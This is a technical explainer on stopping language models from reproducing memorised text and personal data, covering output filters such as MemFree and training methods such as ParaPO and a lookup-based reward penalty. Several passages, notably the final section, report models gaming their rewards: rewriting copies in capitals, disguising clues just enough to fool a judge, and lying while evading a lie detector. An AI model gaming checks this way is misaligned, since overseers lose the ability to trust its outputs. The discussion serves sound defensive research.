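A pattern detector needs no index, so it can stop a copied email address even if nobody indexed the source. But it also stops invented addresses and addresses that the programmer wants to copy from elsewhere in the same project, and it can only stop addresses whose format it recognises. *Not trained on MS closed source* (excors, 2022), on the news site LWN, quotes a 2022 version of GitHub's FAQ that describes the filter as blocking email addresses in standard formats.

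GitHub says in a later FAQ that it "can't guarantee" Copilot will never output personal data. It also says that suggestions resembling personal data in its tests were typically invented and not tied to real people. GitHub could check this by looking up each detected string in its index, but it would still need to check any match against the surrounding code and consider how likely a correct guess was.

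Google also appears to treat copied text and personal data as separate problems. *Prompt Engineer's Guide to Gemini Schemas*, a summary by the marketing agency Dejan, lists a stop reason called SPII, for sensitive personally identifiable information, alongside RECITATION. The Amazon and Kiro guides to code references cover sources and licences but do not mention personal data.

### MemFree: checking each token

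Copilot's exact algorithm is not public, so outsiders cannot easily measure how well this kind of filter works. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a stricter filter of their own, called MemFree, and tested it on models trained on the Pile. MemFree works while the model is generating text:

1. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token.
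2. The program takes the most probable token, adds it to the nine tokens before it, and looks up the resulting 10-gram in a Bloom filter, a compact store that never misses a stored string but occasionally gives a false match.
3. If the filter reports a match, the program rules out that token and tries the next most probable one.
4. The program adds the first token that passes to the output and repeats the process.

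The program only needs to check the 10-gram ending in the new token, because it has already checked the earlier ones. The alternative, which Ippolito and colleagues call "retroactive censoring", is to wait for a complete output, discard it if it matches, and try again. If a model assigns very high probability to a memorised passage, it may generate the same passage every time, so the user gets no output. MemFree instead steers the model to different wording and lets it continue.

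To save space, the researchers stored only 10-grams that occur at least ten times in the Pile, since models are more likely to memorise repeated text. The filter took up 1.6 GB, compared with 40.5 GB for all the 10-grams. One processor core could make 10,000 lookups in 49.8 milliseconds. A 50-token output needed about 42 lookups on average, which would add roughly 0.2 milliseconds.

For the main test, the researchers used passages from the Pile, many of them heavily repeated. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and had it generate the next 50 with greedy decoding. A six-billion-parameter model reproduced more than 12,000 continuations exactly without a filter and four with MemFree. All four occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile, so the filter did not contain them.

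### Near-copies that passed the filter

Outputs generated with MemFree still resembled the originals. Ippolito and colleagues measured the resemblance with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on the short runs of words that two texts share. The average score stayed near 0.6 for models of every size they tested. They treated outputs scoring above 0.75 as near-copies, because every example they inspected above that threshold was clearly memorised.

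A 10-gram filter can let near-copies through because it only forces a change to about one token in every ten. Suppose a model has memorized a 50-token passage perfectly. MemFree rejects the first token because it would complete a 10-gram with the end of the prompt, so the model outputs a different one. The next nine tokens can then be exact, and the filter rejects the eleventh. If this continues, the model changes five tokens and copies the other 45, so the output is 90% identical to the original and contains no forbidden 10-gram. In practice, most outputs needed fewer than five changes.

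Many of the substitutions were trivial, such as writing "Wildife" for "Wildlife", making a word plural or changing a capital letter. Some of the closest copies were repetitive passages or lists of numbers. In one case, the filter rejected part of a web link, and the model switched to a different kind of link and produced an email address. The example doesn't show whether that address was in the original document.

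Short personal details can get past the filter even without a substitution. If Marwick's address is eight tokens long, it is too short to form a 10-gram, so MemFree could block it only if the model also repeated two neighbouring tokens from the training text. If the staff page had "write to" before the address and the model wrote "her email is", the whole address could get through. If the staff page was the only source, the filter would not contain any of its 10-grams, because they occur fewer than ten times.

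Substitution could also make matters worse, because changing a digit in a phone number may produce someone else's number. For personal data, replacing the whole detail with a placeholder or ending the response would be safer.

Shorter n-grams would catch more personal details, but even 10-grams blocked some ordinary text. Ippolito and colleagues looked for stored 10-grams in the reference answers to standard language tests. Nearly 89% of reference summaries of US bills contained at least one, often in the title of a law. For Russian texts, the figure was 99.6%, because the models' tokeniser was designed for English and splits Russian words into many pieces, so ten tokens may be only a few words.

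Some of these matches were errors by the Bloom filter, which had a false-positive rate of about 1%. An output with 100 different 10-grams would have about a 63% chance of at least one false match:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance would fall to about 10%, and the filter would grow from 1.6 GB to about 2.4 GB. MemFree can tolerate such errors because each one usually changes only one token. A filter that discards the whole output would lose far more text to each error.

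### Copied text in a different style

Ippolito and colleagues also tested Copilot with its blocking filter on. Given the original opening of a well-known function from the video game *Quake*, Copilot stopped before completing it. When the prompt was written in a different style, Copilot reproduced the rest of the function with only the style changed, and the filter did not block it.

Copilot sometimes produced near-copies even when the style of the prompt was unchanged. Given text that occurs many times in the Pile, it made small errors in spelling, capitals or spacing that prevented a match. These tests date from 2022, and GitHub now describes the threshold in lexemes, so the current filter might perform differently.

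The researchers found the same ability in models that write English. They gave two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 the openings of 42 open-source licences. The newer version produced close copies of 30 licences when the prompts had their original formatting, and of 13 to 25 when the researchers restyled the prompts. These models had no copying filter, but the results suggest that a filter for exact matches would have missed many of the restyled copies.

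### Blocking an output or changing the model

A filter leaves memorised training data in the model. If a developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can run the model without the filter. MemFree, for example, is a short program that runs alongside the model, so a user can leave it out. A company may also leave the filter out of one of its own products, as with Copilot's agent, which lacks Block mode. Tests of a finished product can therefore be misleading. If a chat service rarely outputs memorised phone numbers, the model may have learned few of them, or the filter may be hiding many. In the second case, another product that uses the same model without the filter could output them.

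Changing the model would protect people wherever it runs, but the available methods have weaknesses. Ippolito and colleagues discuss two methods. Removing duplicates from the training data makes memorisation less likely but does not rule it out. Differentially private training mathematically limits how much any one training example can affect the model, but it made models noticeably worse, and no leading language model used it in 2022. Borkar and colleagues found that removing particular people's details and retraining can make a model start to output other people's addresses.

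Filters are much quicker to update than models. If Marwick complains that an assistant is giving out her address, the developer can add it to a list of blocked strings the same day, while retraining a large model could take weeks or months. The developer still has to act promptly, and GitHub's interval of several months between updates would be too long for a privacy complaint. One index can also serve many models. Microsoft's Azure AI uses GitHub's code referencing, for instance, and a company can replace its model without rebuilding the index.

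A filter can guarantee that no stored string appears in an output if it checks every output in the same form as the stored strings, but it cannot guarantee that no altered version appears. Changing the model could in principle reduce both exact copies and near-copies, because both come from what the model has memorized. A developer can also combine the two approaches. The filter protects users immediately, and its log of blocked outputs shows which details the model still produces, so the developer can target them in later training. That log would itself be a list of personal data and would need the same protection as the index.

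## Training experiments that discourage copying

Developers can try to train a model to copy less instead of filtering its outputs. In several experiments, models reproduced fewer memorised passages after this training, including passages that the researchers had not used in it. Side effects included models losing the ability to recite famous quotations. Most of these experiments used long stretches of ordinary text, so it is unclear whether the same training would stop a model from giving out an email address.

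### Reinforcement learning with a similarity penalty

Kassem (2023), in *Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy*, used reinforcement learning to discourage copying in three GPT-Neo models, all trained on the Pile. The experiment used 15,000 passages of 200 tokens from a public set of easily extracted Pile text. For each passage, a model received 50 tokens and generated the next 50. A program gave higher rewards to outputs that were less similar to the real continuation. A penalty kept the model close to its original version, to discourage meaningless outputs such as blank space.

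Kassem compared three ways of calculating the reward. The simplest was 100 minus the output's BLEU score, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Another combined this with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, in order to favour fluent outputs. The last used BERTScore, which compares texts through word embeddings, and Kassem found that it gave the best balance between changing the text and keeping it fluent. These are the averages with the BERTScore reward on test passages that Kassem had held back from training:

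| Model | BLEU before | BLEU after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 40.4 | 32.3 | 3.85 | 4.01 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 65.8 | 46.8 | 2.18 | 2.64 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 72.8 | 38.2 | 1.92 | 4.46 |

Kassem counted an output as a near-copy if its BLEU score was above 75, the threshold Ippolito and colleagues used. The largest model produced 1,036 near-copies before the training and 321 afterwards. Longer prompts still drew out more of the original text. With 100 extra tokens of context, that model's average BLEU score after the training was 55.4, down from 89.4 but still well above the 38.2 for short prompts.

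The rise in perplexity suggests that the outputs became less fluent, but some of the rise was probably unavoidable. Kassem calculated perplexity with the model from before the training, and text that a model has memorised is bound to have low perplexity under that model. Almost any other continuation would have higher perplexity, even if it were well written.

The training also produced unwanted shortcuts. Early on, the models repeated the memorised text in all capitals or all lower case. Later they changed single words or numbers, and eventually replaced whole phrases. When the training went on too long, they produced question marks or repeated the same word. A case-sensitive search for exact matches would have missed the copies in capitals, so a reward based on such a search would have reinforced them.

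In Kassem's example, the trained model is given "Alice green lives at" and should replace the memorised "187 bob street" with something like "12 red street". That protects Alice, but it gives the user a false address that could belong to somebody else. The reward also depends on the whole 50-token continuation, so a model could get most of the reward by rewording the text around a phone number and leaving the number intact. The test passages had no labels for personal data, so the results do not show how often either happened.

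### ParaPO: training on pairs of originals and paraphrases

*ParaPO* describes a method of the same name, short for Paraphrase Preference Optimization, which does not score new outputs during training. It uses a fixed set of pairs, each made up of a memorised passage and a paraphrase of it, and has four steps:

1. The researchers took a million documents from the part of the Pile that comes from Common Crawl. They prompted the model with the first 64 tokens of each and compared its next 32 tokens with the real text.
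2. They kept the 16,000 passages, each 96 tokens long, that the model had reproduced most closely. They measured closeness with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of tokens that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps.
3. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, rewrote each passage in different words with the same meaning.
4. The researchers fine-tuned the original model to prefer the paraphrases, using a standard method called direct preference optimisation.

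For an original passage x and its paraphrase y, the training minimises this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β log [p(y)/p₀(y)] − β log [p(x)/p₀(x)])

Here p is the probability the current model gives to a text, p₀ is the probability the model gave it before the training, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^−z). The constant β, which was 0.1 in these experiments, controls how strongly a change in probability affects the loss. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it falls whenever the paraphrase becomes more probable relative to the original.

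At the start, p equals p₀ for both texts, and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If the paraphrase's probability then stays the same while the original becomes about 22,000 times less probable, the loss falls to 0.31. Spread evenly over 96 tokens, this change lowers each token's probability by only about 10%, so small changes in token probabilities can make a long exact copy very unlikely.

The researchers tested the base models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The "Web" and "Books" columns below give the share of test passages for which the model's continuation scored above 0.5 on ROUGE-L, meaning it reproduced roughly half of the real text in order. "Creative writing" is the share of 11-grams in the model's stories, poems and speeches that infini-gram found in the Pile. "Quotations" is the share of public-domain books and poems whose opening the model could reproduce on request, judged by the same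 ROUGE-L threshold.

| Model | Web | Books | Creative writing | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.4% | 15.6% | 17.3% | 26.5% |
| … after unlearning the books | 28.3% | 0.0% | 17.7% | 17.0% |
| … after training on paraphrases alone | 31.9% | 11.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| … after ParaPO with random passages | 24.4% | 12.6% | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| … after ParaPO | 21.6% | 1.6% | 12.9% | 1.5% |
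| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.3% | 1.8% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| … after ParaPO | 29.5% | 0.6% | 10.2% | 12.5% |

None of the test passages were in the training pairs, so the 90% fall in Llama's copying from books must come from a more general change in the model. Unlearning, which trains a model to make a chosen set of texts less probable, eliminated copying from those books but had little effect on web text and none on creative writing. A developer using unlearning to remove personal data would therefore probably need to list every detail, while a method like ParaPO might also reduce copying of unlisted details.

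The comparison with random passages shows that the choice of examples matters. The researchers suggest that if the model has memorised neither text in a pair, it has no consistent basis for preferring one. When it has memorised one of them, it can learn to lower the probability of memorised text in general. Across 10,000 documents that the researchers had not used in training, probability tended to fall most for those that were originally most predictable to the model.

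### Why long copies fell and short ones may not

ParaPO reduced long matches much more than short ones. In Llama's stories, the share of 11-grams found in the Pile fell from 17.3% to 14.0%, but the share of 5-grams fell only from 99.0% to 98.4%. In speeches by Tulu 3 8B, an assistant model built on Llama 3.1 8B, 11-gram overlap fell from 16.8% to 10.6%, while 5-gram overlap stayed at 98.4%. The researchers suspect that the model learned to depart from a memorised text only after repeating a long stretch of it.

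If they are right, the method would do little to protect short personal details, because the model could finish an eight-token email address before it stopped copying. But the 5-gram figures are not direct evidence of this. Nearly every five-token phrase in ordinary English occurs somewhere in the Pile, so 5-gram overlap would stay high even if a model had stopped copying altogether.

The earlier calculation gives another reason for doubt. If each token becomes 10% less probable, an exact copy of a 96-token passage becomes 22,000 times less likely, but an eight-token address keeps 43% of its original probability:

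0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

The paraphrases may also contain the personal data. Suppose a memorised page reads "For herbarium loans, write to ilse.marwick@harrowgate.example", and the paraphrase is "To borrow specimens, contact ilse.marwick@harrowgate.example". Both contain the address, so training the model to prefer the paraphrase would do little to make the address less probable. To protect Marwick, a developer would have to replace the address in the paraphrase, perhaps with "the curator".

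*ParaPO* did not measure copying of personal data. In *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, Joshi and Smith report about 80% less extraction of personal data from the Enron emails than after ordinary fine-tuning, but their method applies while a model is learning from the emails, not afterwards.

### Assistant training already reduces copying

Before the researchers applied ParaPO to Tulu 3 8B, its ordinary training had already reduced copying. Fine-tuning on example conversations lowered Llama's score for web text from 33.4% to 22.1% and its score for books from about 16% to 1.8%. Later preference training and reinforcement learning brought the scores to 19.9% and 1.2%. Copying in creative writing fell from 17.3% to 8.7%, a larger fall than ParaPO achieved with the base model. But the share of quotations that the model could recite rose slightly, from 26.5% to 28.0%.

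An experiment with a copying penalty needs a comparison model that receives the same training without the penalty. Otherwise, researchers could credit the penalty with an improvement that ordinary assistant training would have produced. Less copying of web pages and books also doesn't guarantee less copying of personal data. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, further training on harmless questions made Enron addresses easier to extract.

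The researchers also tried to control copying through the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. Telling Tulu 3 to write original text only reduced web copying from 19.9% to 16.0%. They then used a version of ParaPO training with two fixed system prompts, "Copying: Yes" and "Copying: No". When the prompt allowed copying, the training rewarded the original passage instead of the paraphrase. Half the training data consisted of ordinary preference examples, to preserve the model's other abilities.

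| Tulu 3 8B | Web | Creative writing | Quotations | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19.9% | 8.7% | 28.0% | 78.2 |
| ParaPO | 15.7% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 74.3 |
| ParaPO with "Copying: No" | 7.6% | 6.3% | 10.5% | 71.9 |
| ParaPO with "Copying: Yes" | 16.1% | 8.6% | 27.5% | 76.2 |

The last column is the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. With "Copying: Yes", the model could recite almost as many quotations as before. With "Copying: No", web copying fell by more than half, but so did quotation, and the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general assistant responses, fell from 32.8 to 23.9. When the ordinary preference examples were left out of training, "Copying: No" reduced web copying to 0.1%, but the AlpacaEval 2 score fell to 5.2.

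### Memorised text that remains in the weights

The training cannot have erased the quotations, because a system prompt could bring them back. Anyone who can download the weights can also train the model further, and rewarding it for copying may recover text that the developer had suppressed.

Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, used reinforcement learning to find out which texts a model had trained on. They gave the model the beginning of a candidate text, had it generate several continuations, and rewarded those that shared more words with the real one. After several rounds of training, they measured how well the model could reconstruct each candidate. They hypothesized that texts from the training data would become easier to reconstruct than other texts.

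A strong reward could teach the model to reproduce every candidate text, including those it had not seen before. To limit this, the researchers compared each output with a pool containing the real continuation and several unrelated ones, and based the reward on the best match. An output could therefore earn a reward without resembling the real continuation, but a model that had already memorized that continuation was more likely to match it.

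The experiment tested Olmo 3 7B on scientific papers from its training data and on later papers it had not seen. The best version of the method scored 0.92 at telling the two groups apart, where 0.5 is chance. Sampling continuations without extra training scored 0.82, and the best method based on the model's confidence scored 0.71. With the extra training, the continuations contained on average 5.0% of the short word sequences in the real training text, compared with 2.4% without it.

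The newer papers may also have differed in subject and vocabulary, which would make the two groups easier to separate. A harder test on Qwen2 7B used different versions of Wikipedia articles to reduce such differences. The method scored only 0.61 on this test, compared with 0.54 for sampling alone, and the continuations contained slightly less of the real text than before. The evidence that this training recovers hidden memorized text is much stronger for some texts than for others.

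Yin and colleagues also compared different kinds of reward. One based on shared words scored 0.81, one based on another language model's judgement 0.79, and one based on embeddings 0.77, compared with 0.75 without training. The differences are modest, but they suggest that rewards for exact wording work at least as well on memorised text as rewards for similar meaning. Kassem preferred the embedding reward, but for a different purpose, because the new text in that experiment had to be fluent as well as different.

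A developer could use the same approach to test whether a copying penalty worked. After training a model not to output certain phone numbers, the developer could reward a copy of the model for reconstructing those numbers and a matched set that the model had never seen. If the copy learned to reconstruct the suppressed numbers faster than the unseen ones, the model would still contain traces of the suppressed numbers. Neither *ParaPO* nor Yin and colleagues ran this test on a model trained not to copy.

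Other methods target particular texts or the weights that store them. Sakarvadia (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, found that unlearning methods removed memorised text faster and more effectively than fine-tuning, and could locate it precisely in the weights. Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Obliviate*, change the probabilities of selected tokens within a memorised passage so that the model can no longer reproduce it exactly. That could be enough for a long copyrighted passage, but for a phone number it has the same drawback as MemFree's substitutions.

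### Lost quotations, lower test scores and odd phrases

ParaPO does not distinguish between a memorised web page and a poem that a user has requested. After ParaPO training on ordinary web passages, Llama could recite the openings of only 1.5% of the books and poems in the test, down from 26.5%. An equally broad penalty on repeating personal data could prevent an assistant from giving out a company's helpline number or a government office's address, which people often want repeated exactly.

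Llama also lost some general ability, with scores falling from 64.0 to 61.2 on a test of knowledge, from 58.0 to 53.5 on maths problems and from 63.3 to 59.8 on reasoning. Qwen lost about one point on the knowledge test but improved on the other two, so the method does not always cause these losses. For Tulu 3, replacing a tenth of the paraphrase pairs with ordinary preference examples kept instruction following at 78.2 and raised quotation recall from 5.5% to 16.5%, but overlap in creative writing fell less, to 7.1% instead of 5.5%.

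A reward for avoiding any match with the training data could also affect the quality of a model's writing. Researchers already use the absence of matches as a measure of originality. The Creativity Index, for example, is the average share of a text's n-grams that do not occur in a large corpus, for every length from five to 11:

Creativity Index = average over n = 5, …, 11 of (1 − share of n-grams found in the corpus)

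ParaPO raised this score for Llama's stories from 0.378 to 0.408. To find out whether unmatched phrases are creative, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to read short pieces of fiction by people and language models. The writers judged whether selected phrases made sense alone, made sense in context and seemed original. A phrase counted as creative only if it passed all three tests. The researchers then used infini-gram to measure how unusual each phrase was relative to the training data of the study's two OLMo models.

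More unusual phrases were more likely to be creative, but about 91% of the ratings in the most unusual quarter did not meet the standard. This is partly because creative phrases are rare, since the writers rated only 7% of all phrases as original. About a quarter of the creative phrases were less unusual than average.

In text by the OLMo models, the more unusual phrases were less likely to make sense in context, which is the more worrying result for a training reward. For OLMo 2, each increase of one standard deviation in unusualness reduced the odds of a phrase making sense by about 38%. Human writing showed no such pattern. Results for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 were in the same direction, but the sample was too small to be conclusive. For example, GPT-5 described a whisper that "embarrassed the chairs".

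These results are correlations, and Saakyan and colleagues did not train a model to produce unusual phrases. The Creativity Index also had some value as a measure of quality, because differences in it helped predict which of two passages expert writers preferred, though GPT-5's counts of original phrases predicted this slightly better. Still, a model rewarded for every unmatched n-gram could learn to write strange phrases instead of good ones. A penalty only for copied personal data would carry much less of this risk, because it would not affect most of the wording.

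### A copying penalty during live training

*CompassPlay* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model wrote theorems for a second model, the solver, to prove. For each new theorem, the first model received an existing one, called the seed, as a starting point. Its reward was higher if practising on the new theorem would change the solver's weights in a similar way to practising on the seed.

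The easiest way to earn this reward was to copy the seed. After 75 rounds of training, 96% of the theorems eligible for the reward were close copies, and an audit found that many differed from the seed only in the names they used. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a novelty factor:

new reward = old reward × (1 − J)

J is the Jaccard similarity of the two statements, calculated from single tokens instead of longer n-grams. A perfect copy has a similarity of 1 and earns nothing. With this factor, close copies stayed below 0.5% of the eligible theorems from round 60 to round 150.

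The novelty factor did not produce useful theorems by itself. Compared with a standard reward based on difficulty, the solver proved an average of 13.6 more target theorems with the combined reward and 7.9 fewer with the novelty factor alone, over most of the first 115 rounds. The researchers ran each version only once and had 3,323 target theorems, so differences this small could be due to chance. But the result fits Kassem's experience that a model can avoid copying by producing useless text.

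In this experiment, the model copied from its prompt, not from memory, and the program had to compare each theorem with only one seed. Kassem likewise compared each output with a single known continuation. *ParaPO* searched the whole Pile through infini-gram, but only to measure copying after training. No published experiment seems to have used an index of the entire training corpus to calculate the reward during training.

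## What a lookup-based penalty would require

To use an index of the training data in the reward, a developer would have to work out the design from related experiments and arithmetic. In the design below, the examples are invented and the costs are estimates, except for results credited to a named study.

The simplest version subtracts a fixed amount for each leaked detail:

reward = task score − w × n

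The task score is whatever the developer already uses to judge outputs, and w sets the size of the penalty. The program counts each different string once, however often the output repeats it, and n is the number of strings that meet three conditions:

1. A pattern detector recognises the string as personal data.
2. The string is absent from the prompt and from anything a tool returned.
3. The string is in the index of the training data.

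### Four outputs and their rewards

Suppose w is 0.5 and each of these outputs has a task score of 0.8:

| Phone number in the output | In the conversation | In the index | n | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilse Marwick's home number, from an old newsletter | no | yes | 1 | 0.3 |
| A colleague's number that the user pasted in | yes | yes | 0 | 0.8 |
| A seed company's public helpline | no | yes | 1 | 0.3 |
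| An invented number for Marwick | no | no | 0 | 0.8 |

The formula handles the first two outputs correctly. But it penalises the assistant for giving a helpline number that the company wants people to have, and does not penalise an invented number, even if it belongs to a stranger. A made-up helpline number would therefore get a higher total score than the real one unless the task score also dropped for false information, and many scoring programs cannot check a phone number.

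A stricter rule would penalise any personal detail absent from the conversation, whether or not it is in the index. This would remove the advantage of inventing numbers. *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) compares two similar rules for training a model to rewrite people's comments so that readers cannot infer the writer's age, job or other attributes. During training, a fixed copy of the model tried to infer the attributes from each rewrite. When the reward fell only for correct guesses, the model learned to disguise clues just well enough to mislead that copy. A stronger model could still infer 43.0% of the attributes in a difficult test set, compared with 37.7% when the reward fell for every confident guess.

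The stricter rule needs no index, but it would also penalise harmless inventions, such as a phone number for a novelist's character or a programmer's list of fake customers. A developer could apply the stricter rule when the user asks about a real person or organisation and use the index for everything else.

### Excluding details from the conversation

The conversation is easy to check because it is short enough to search directly. The program puts each detected string into a standard format and looks for it in the user's messages, attached documents and tool results.

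The program should exempt a string only if the user or a tool supplied it before the model first produced it. An agent could put a memorised number into a web search, receive a page that contains it, and then give the number to the user. If the program searched the whole conversation afterwards, it would find the number in the search results and wrongly exempt it.

Even then, repeating a detail from the conversation may be wrong. An agent that books a medical appointment might have access to the user's full insurance records, which the receptionist does not need. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to handle such cases, using a reward much like the lookup penalty. They generated about 700 tasks, each with a list of keywords that the answer should include and another of keywords it should leave out. A program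 then searched each answer for both:

reward = share of required keywords present − share of restricted keywords present

After this training, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model left out all the restricted information in 75.0% of its test answers, up from 46.9%, and included everything required in 67.2%, up from 62.5%. The 14-billion-parameter version also disclosed less, but its share of complete answers fell slightly, from 67.2% to 64.1%. The test set had only 73 tasks, although leakage also fell on a separate benchmark with human annotations.

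String matching can therefore work as a training signal when someone has already decided which strings are private. An index of training data contains millions of strings, with no labels showing which ones are private.

### The computing cost of one training step

Suppose that in each training step, the model generates eight outputs of 1,000 tokens for each of 512 prompts, for a total of 4,096 outputs and about 4.1 million tokens. On the machine that Liu and colleagues used for OLMoTrace, a lookup takes about 960 disk reads, and the disks allow 80,000 reads per second.

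Tracing every token would take:

4,096,000 × 960 / 80,000 ≈ 49,000 seconds, or 13.7 hours

Looking up one detected string per output would take:

4,096 × 960 / 80,000 ≈ 49 seconds

Over 1,000 training steps, tracing every token would take 19 months, while looking up only detected strings would take 14 hours. To trace every token in a minute per step, the developer would need about 820 such machines, each with its own copy of the index. Looking up only detected strings is practical, and a small in-memory filter of personal data would avoid most of the disk reads. The program could also check each finished output while the model is still generating others.

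### Too few leaks to learn from

The larger problem is that leaks are rare in ordinary use. Many developers train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model generates a group of outputs for the same prompt and the algorithm compares them with each other. It calculates an advantage for each output:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

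Outputs with a positive advantage become more probable, and those with a negative advantage become less probable. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that if every output in a group has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If each of G outputs has a probability p of leaking, *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives a formula that applies to the chance of all of them having the same result:

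p^G + (1 − p)^G

For groups of eight, the formula gives these numbers of useful groups, meaning those that contain both leaking and non-leaking outputs:

| Chance that an output leaks | Useful groups | Number out of 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 4 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 40 |
| 10% | 57% | 292 |
| 50% | 99% | 508 |
| 90% | 57% | 292 |
| 99% | 7.7% | 40 |

If one output in 1,000 leaks, only about four of the 512 groups can help train the model not to leak. The other groups can still improve its performance on the task. The last row shows that the penalty also has little effect on the most strongly memorised details. If the model gives Marwick's number in all eight outputs, every output loses the same 0.5 and their advantages do not change.

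Most of the four useful groups would contain only one leak. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that GRPO's updates are noisy when one kind of result is this rare. GRPO also applies an output's advantage to all its tokens, so a single leaked number would make the greeting and layout of that output less probable too. Separating the number from the text around it would take many more examples.

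A larger penalty w would not help when all eight task scores are equal. If one output leaks, its advantage is about −2.6 for any positive w, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels w out. The size of w matters when the task scores differ. If graders give 0.9 to answers with Marwick's number and 0.5 to answers without it, w must be more than 0.4 for leaking to earn a lower reward.

Partial credit would give more of the outputs different scores. In *GRASP*, the reward also depended on the guessing model's confidence. Without this part, outputs often tied, and the test model inferred 62.6% of attributes in the main test set, about the same as from the original comments. With it, the test model inferred 23.4%. Partial credit is riskier for phone numbers, because a model could reduce its penalty by changing one digit and giving out somebody else's number.

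*DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that discards groups in which every output has the same result and tries new prompts until it has a full batch. At a leak rate of one in 1,000, filling a batch of 512 groups would take about 64,000 prompts and 514,000 outputs. The system would also discard outputs that could have helped train the model on the task. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) instead generates more outputs for prompts that rarely produce the result of interest, but a prompt with a leak rate of one in 1,000 would need 693 outputs for an even chance of at least one leak.

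A more efficient solution is to take prompts from the training data. The developer finds documents that contain personal details, gives the model the text before each detail, and keeps the prompts that sometimes lead to a leak. At an average leak rate of 10% per prompt, about 900 prompts would fill the 512 groups. The developer would also know which detail to look for in each output, so they would need the index only to catch other people's details.

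These prompts look like web pages, not requests, so a model might learn not to complete a staff directory but still answer "What is Ilse Marwick's home number?" In *ParaPO*, the effect of training on web passages spread to books and creative writing, but the paper did not test personal data. The developer could turn some of the passages into questions and keep others for testing, to see whether the training carries over.

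### Public numbers and correct guesses

Exempting strings that occur often in the training data could protect the seed company's helpline, but it would also exempt many of the details that models are most likely to leak. A lookup already returns the number of occurrences, and a national helpline is likely to be on many pages. However, a private number in an email signature can also recur hundreds of times, and repetition makes memorisation more likely.

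Counting documents would prevent one page that repeats a number from inflating the total, and counting separate websites would do the same for a number in the footer of every page on a site. Neither count would help a small charity whose public number is on a single page. A more reliable method would be to retrieve a few of the matching passages and have a language model judge whether the number belongs to an organisation or a private person. The program could store each judgement for reuse, so this would take little extra computation. Some cases would remain unclear, such as a plumber who uses one mobile phone for work and family.

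The penalty also applies to correct guesses. Suppose Marwick and a new colleague both have addresses in the usual firstname.surname form, but only Marwick's is in the training data. A model that works out both addresses from the people's names loses 0.5 for hers and nothing for the colleague's. Since the model cannot distinguish the two cases, training would discourage it from guessing addresses in general.

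A developer could use Luo and colleagues' cue score to exempt addresses that are easy to derive from the prompt. This would also exempt some memorised addresses, but the loss of privacy would be small, because anyone who knew Marwick's name and employer could make the same guess. But a developer who considers any disclosure of a working address harmful has no reason to exempt guesses.

Invented phone numbers cause a similar problem because some match by chance. If each of the 4,096 outputs contained a random US number, about one would match a phone-like string in the Pile. If phone-like strings are equally common in OLMo 2's training data, an index of that data would produce about ten chance matches, more than the four real leaks. Removing part numbers and other false detections from the index would reduce these chance matches.

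### Refusing to give any contact details

The easiest way for a model to avoid the penalty is to stop giving out contact details. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh saw a similar shortcut when they set no limit on length, because a nearly empty rewrite reveals nothing. They then gave a reward of −1 to any rewrite that was less than half or more than twice the length of the original, or that scored too low for usefulness.

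Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Candour*, trained models to answer questions about company records with more or less detail depending on the user's role. One part of the reward penalised revealing restricted facts, and another encouraged the right amount of detail for each role. With both parts, answers from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 98 words for interns and 376 for executives. Without the part about detail, the averages fell to 51 and 62 words, and the share of answers that leaked restricted facts rose from 6.3% to 29.8%.

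A lookup penalty would need to be balanced by a similar reward for useful answers. In Lan and colleagues' formula, an answer that contains none of the listed keywords scores 0, while one that includes all the required keywords and no restricted ones scores 1. A developer could add training requests for contact details of helplines and government offices, and for numbers from the user's own documents, and reward the assistant for answering correctly. Separate test prompts of the same kind would show whether the assistant had become less helpful. Llama's loss of quotations in *ParaPO* shows why such a test is needed.

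### Learning to evade the search

A model could also keep giving out the number in a form that the search does not recognise. Kassem's models took such a shortcut by repeating memorised text in capitals. Converting strings to a standard format undoes the simplest changes, but a developer cannot list every possible one.

Cundy and Gleave (2025) provide more general evidence in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They used a lie detector to help label training examples and then trained models on those labels. Their setup rewarded undetected lies more than true answers, and detected lies less. When the detector missed more than about 30% of lies, models trained with GRPO lied in over 85% of their answers and almost always evaded the detector. When it caught more than 90% of lies, the models became mostly honest.

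A developer can estimate the equivalent figure for a lookup by using prompts from the training data, where the leaked detail is known in advance. A person or language model reads a sample of outputs and marks every recognisable version of the detail, and the developer calculates the share that the lookup found. Repeating this during training would show whether the model is learning to evade the lookup. If exact matches fell by 90% but the reader still found the detail in most outputs, the model would have learned to write it in forms the lookup misses.
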